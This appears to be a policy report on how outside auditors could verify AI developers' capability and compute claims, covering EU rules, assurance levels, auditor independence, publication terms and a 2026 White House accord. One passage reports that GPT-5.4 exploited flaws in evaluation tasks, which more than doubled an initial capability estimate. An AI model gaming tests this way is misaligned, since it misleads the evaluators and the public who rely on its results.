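The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations matches the most advanced models and may pose systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. It must also document the computing resources and energy used, and the Commission's AI Office can request this documentation.

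In its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) sets out what to include in the training figure.

| Include | May leave out |
|---|---|
| All computing that directly adjusts the model's parameters | Evaluations that do not improve the model |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training any models whose weights the developer merged into this one | Training a larger model whose outputs taught this one |
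| Other computing that contributes to the model's capabilities | Exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. But it can leave out a failed experiment, even one that used a great deal of compute. The legally required figure may therefore be far smaller than the company's total compute for capabilities research.

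Developers can estimate the total from their chips or from the model's design. The developer must document its assumptions and uncertainties, and the estimate must be accurate to within 30% in its own best judgment. With that margin, the true total could exceed the threshold if the reported figure is above about 7.7 × 10^24. The guidelines are not legally binding, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

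Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore question a compute figure, but the guidelines do not require an independent auditor to check the figure first. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The compute threshold covers only training, so it does not apply to claims such as OpenAI's average of three ChatGPT Pro hours per mathematical result.

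The United States requires less. Companies there have no duty to disclose most information about how they develop AI, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Two bills introduced in the summer of 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports on AI models that companies use internally. The provisions that Fist and colleagues describe concern risks, incidents and models that speed up AI research, and none would require a company to show an auditor its job log.

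## Who audits, with what access and on whose terms

To regrade a sample, rerun a test or audit a compute record, an auditor needs material that only the developer has, such as the full list of attempts, the model or the job log. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually share such material under individually negotiated contracts, which the public rarely sees. The contract determines what auditors can examine and what they can say afterward, so readers need to know its terms as well as the result.

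### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface, and a little non-public information about it | Most of what the company says, including that its documents match its practice |
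| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, compute records, interviews with staff | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
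| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs everywhere, inspections at short notice, several independently chosen audit teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level that outside assessments had reached, and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They very roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

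The levels are meant for claims about safety and security, but they also fit a self-graded capability claim. Suppose a developer announces that its model solved 10% of 4,000 problems and states how much compute this took. An AAL-1 auditor could give the model new problems of a similar kind and check whether it solves a similar share, but would have to trust the developer's list of attempts and its compute figure.

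An AAL-2 auditor could also rerun part of the original test, regrade a random sample of outputs, and compare the list of attempts with samples of the test logs. These checks should expose lenient grading or cherry-picked results, as long as nobody at the company is deliberately hiding anything.

Deliberately hidden failures are much harder to find. AAL-3 is designed to detect undisclosed major training runs, but a search for a proof may use only a tiny share of a large developer's computing power. Only AAL-4 is meant to catch hidden jobs that small. A developer's statement that it made no other attempts may therefore be the hardest part of its claim to verify.

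Few capability claims justify that much effort. OpenAI estimated that the search for its ten results in August used about $2,000 in tokens. Even the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost 150 times as much, though one audit could cover many announcements. AAL-2 seems a sensible target for a claim that influences large investments or government policy.

### Who pays

Companies have long chosen and paid the accountants who audit their finances, and this arrangement has sometimes failed badly. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Andersen also sold consulting services to Enron, so a dispute over the accounts would have put its consulting fees at risk as well as its audit fee. After Enron and other scandals, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors. Brundage and colleagues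 want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, though some decline it. The company never makes this compensation depend on the results. Brundage and colleagues agree that payment must not depend on results but think this is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on favorable findings.

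Refusing payment does not completely solve the problem. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites a disclosure by METR, a nonprofit that gets free computing and access to unreleased models from AI companies but takes no other payment from them. METR acknowledges that these benefits are incentives for "a cordial relationship".

Conflicts of interest like Andersen's are already appearing in AI. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. NPR reports that neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release. There is no evidence that the relationship has affected any finding, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep assurance strictly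 separate from consulting.

In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. Such a threshold would be hard to apply to AI because there are few leading developers. A firm that earned equal fees from six developers and had no other clients would get about 17% of its revenue from each.

Brundage and colleagues therefore call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. AAL-3 would require the money to come from a source other than the audited company. One possibility is a common fund that all developers pay into, with a separate body assigning the auditors. Developers would still bear the cost, but none could punish an auditor by withholding the next contract.

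### Who picks the auditor and the sample

The developer usually picks the auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that this has caused recurring problems in other industries, because a company can shop around for a favorable auditor. They recommend standard contract terms so that auditors cannot compete by accepting less access or weaker publication rights.

There are also few auditors to choose from. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. Many people with the right expertise have worked for AI companies or know people who do. METR disclosed that it shares a research center with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff.

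Many experts also own shares in the companies, and excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar only lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit. Everyone else would have to disclose their shares. Someone who had recently left the company could still work on a narrow technical part of the audit.

The auditor has to select the sample, no matter who appoints the auditor, because a developer could steer the experts toward its best outputs. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. Otherwise a company could satisfy a promise to be audited by submitting only the parts it knows are sound.

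Some outside reviews leave most of these choices to the developer. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders to review the methods and results of its tests of the worst harm the model could do, because few organizations outside the big AI companies could run such large experiments themselves. OpenAI made changes in response to some of the reviewers' recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. This kind of review can find a badly designed test, but Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) points out that it cannot catch mistakes that arise only when someone runs the test.

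Developers also advise outsiders on how to run their models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to include at least a baseline run with Codex, its coding agent. The request is reasonable because a weak set-up understates what a model can do. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Auditors can accept such advice as long as they report which settings came from the developer.

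An auditor also needs a rule for cases where the company withholds information. Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence say so in a qualified opinion or decline to give an opinion. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. For example, an auditor who never saw the failed attempts should state that the success rate is unverified.

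### Who can publish, edit or delay

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before publishing research. Assessors must also keep confidential the outputs of unreleased models, anything they discover by using them, and the terms of the contract. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and others have published reports after such a review. But the excerpts do not limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusal or set a deadline for deciding.

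Under terms like these, an assessor who found that an unreleased model performed worse than its developer had announced would need the developer's permission to publish the finding. Such a contract would have covered every output of the model behind OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics results.

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for outside evaluators to work inside the company with the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University,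 expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

Some redactions should be allowed, since even the questions in a biosecurity test can be dangerous to publish. A reasonable compromise would let the developer point out factual errors and request redactions by a fixed date, but leave the wording to the auditor. The auditor's report would state what kind of information was redacted and why. Auditors of a capability claim should always publish the number of attempts, the excluded cases and the grader's error rate, which reveal little about how a model works.

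Developers can also weaken an audit by leaving too little time for it. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. NPR reports that SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

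Four days would be far too short for checking research mathematics, where refereeing a single proof can take more than a day of expert time. But most checks of a capability claim can wait, unlike a safety test before a release. A developer can announce its result as unverified, preserve the records and let the auditor finish later.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". If an evaluator refuses, the company may give access to a less demanding evaluator instead.

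### Why developers limit access

Security is the developers' strongest argument for limiting auditors' access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, and every additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Trade secrets are also a concern, particularly if one auditor works for several competitors. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law may restrict access to some training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

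The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says that completely rerunning a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing, may reveal proprietary techniques, and may need infrastructure that the developer cannot share securely. Even a complete rerun may give slightly different results because the models' outputs vary from run to run. The Forum says assessors more commonly repeat only results that are surprising, safety-critical, or close to a threshold that would trigger precautions.

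Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have secrets too, since they may need to hide their test questions from the developer to keep them held out. The paper calls protecting both sides' secrets "mutual privacy".

Other industries have found ways to share sensitive information. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" may examine confidential records, but its members stay out of business decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. In food safety and vehicle emissions testing, regulators run their own test environments. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers.

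Secure hardware could reduce the need for trust on both sides. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried an evaluation system that protects both the model and the test, though only on small systems not in commercial use. Security is therefore a good reason to control how an auditor sees the records, but a weaker reason to refuse access altogether.

### Access and evidence

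Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make outside evaluations useful now that major companies have promised access. Chiodo answers that auditors mainly need to talk to people. He considers a million documents as useless to an auditor as none, presumably because nobody can find the important ones without help. For a capability claim, the person who launched the runs could explain in a few minutes which log entries belong to the announced test and which to earlier trials.

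Auditors also need time to examine the model's outputs. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that the model had exploited flaws in some of the tasks, and METR's estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator with the same access but no time to read the outputs would have published a figure more than twice as high.

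Evaluators who work inside a company could avoid some of these problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses risks that arise while the company is developing the model or using it internally. Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in the argument. The same reasoning applies to capability claims, because an evaluator who is present when a test begins can record every attempt, while an outsider who arrives after the announcement would have to reconstruct some of them from logs.

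But embedded evaluators may become too close to the staff. Krywko quotes Edwards, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Financial auditors face the same risk, and US rules require the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to hand over after five years. AI evaluators could rotate much sooner, although there may not be enough qualified people to replace them.

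### What companies have promised

Most company policies on outside testing concern safety. The Frontier Model Forum describes three uses for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own work, testing a claim with different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. The first is closest to verification, but the Forum's report excludes general performance evaluations and broader auditing, so a member company could follow all of the report's advice without letting an outsider check a mathematics score.

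In May 2026, OpenAI advised outside evaluators running capability tests to report the exact system and tools, the number of attempts, the cost, and how they checked for cheating or leaked answers. It also asked for the expected cost per success where possible. OpenAI did not follow this advice in its own October mathematics release, which omitted the number of attempts per problem and the cost of the failures. It broke no promise, since the advice was for outside evaluators, but it evidently knows that readers need these figures.

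The broadest promise so far is a voluntary accord that President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess it, and report to an independent committee of the board.

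NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) notes that the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that the accord has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding". It is still a notable change for the administration, which had been skeptical of outside evaluators. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed their assessments as "pseudoscience".

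The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work.

These auditors will assess safety controls, including monitoring of dangerous capabilities, so they might check a company's finding that its model cannot help build a biological weapon. The accord does not call for them to check how many open problems a model solved or how much compute that took, though a company could add this to the contract.

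### An independent group with a different task

AGMAI, the group of nine mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about its October release, is unusually independent. OpenAI first approached some of the members about setting up an advisory board for the company. Those members instead formed their own group, with OpenAI's agreement, and invited others to join. Members take no payment, publish their recommendations and offer advice to any AI company whose models significantly affect mathematics.

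Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that the Institute for Advanced Study provides technical support and that members have accepted no restrictions on what they say publicly except obvious confidentiality requirements. He acknowledges that AI companies can ignore the group's advice and will probably present its statements in whatever way suits them.

AGMAI exists to advise on how companies present and release results. Its published terms do not include checking proofs or any right to inspect model runs or compute records. OpenAI's consultation with AGMAI is therefore not evidence that the October results are correct, even though several members are among the world's leading mathematicians. Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic, by contrast, have deep access but also a commercial tie to the company. Verifying a capability claim requires access, independence and an explicit assignment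 to check that claim.

### Legal duties

No law seems to require outside verification of capability claims such as OpenAI's. NPR reported at the end of September 2026 that no law requires third-party evaluations of AI models. The European Union's AI Act only recommends that large developers use them, and a company can announce a score without waiting for the European Commission to check it.

State laws in the United States also focus on safety. According to a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover information security and partly cover misuse and unintended behavior. A claim to have solved open problems in mathematics falls outside those categories, so a safety audit under such laws would not necessarily examine it.

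The US government also has a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Government testers do not depend on fees from the companies, but their work is useful to outsiders only if they publish it. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the companies covered by the framework, the government's partners and the criteria they use are secret.

Publicly traded US companies must have an independent auditor examine their annual accounts, so a listed AI developer needs an auditor for its revenue but not for its models' test scores. Laws against misleading investors and customers can still apply to a false capability claim, but usually only after someone has challenged it. Proving the claim false may require records that the developer never had to show an auditor.
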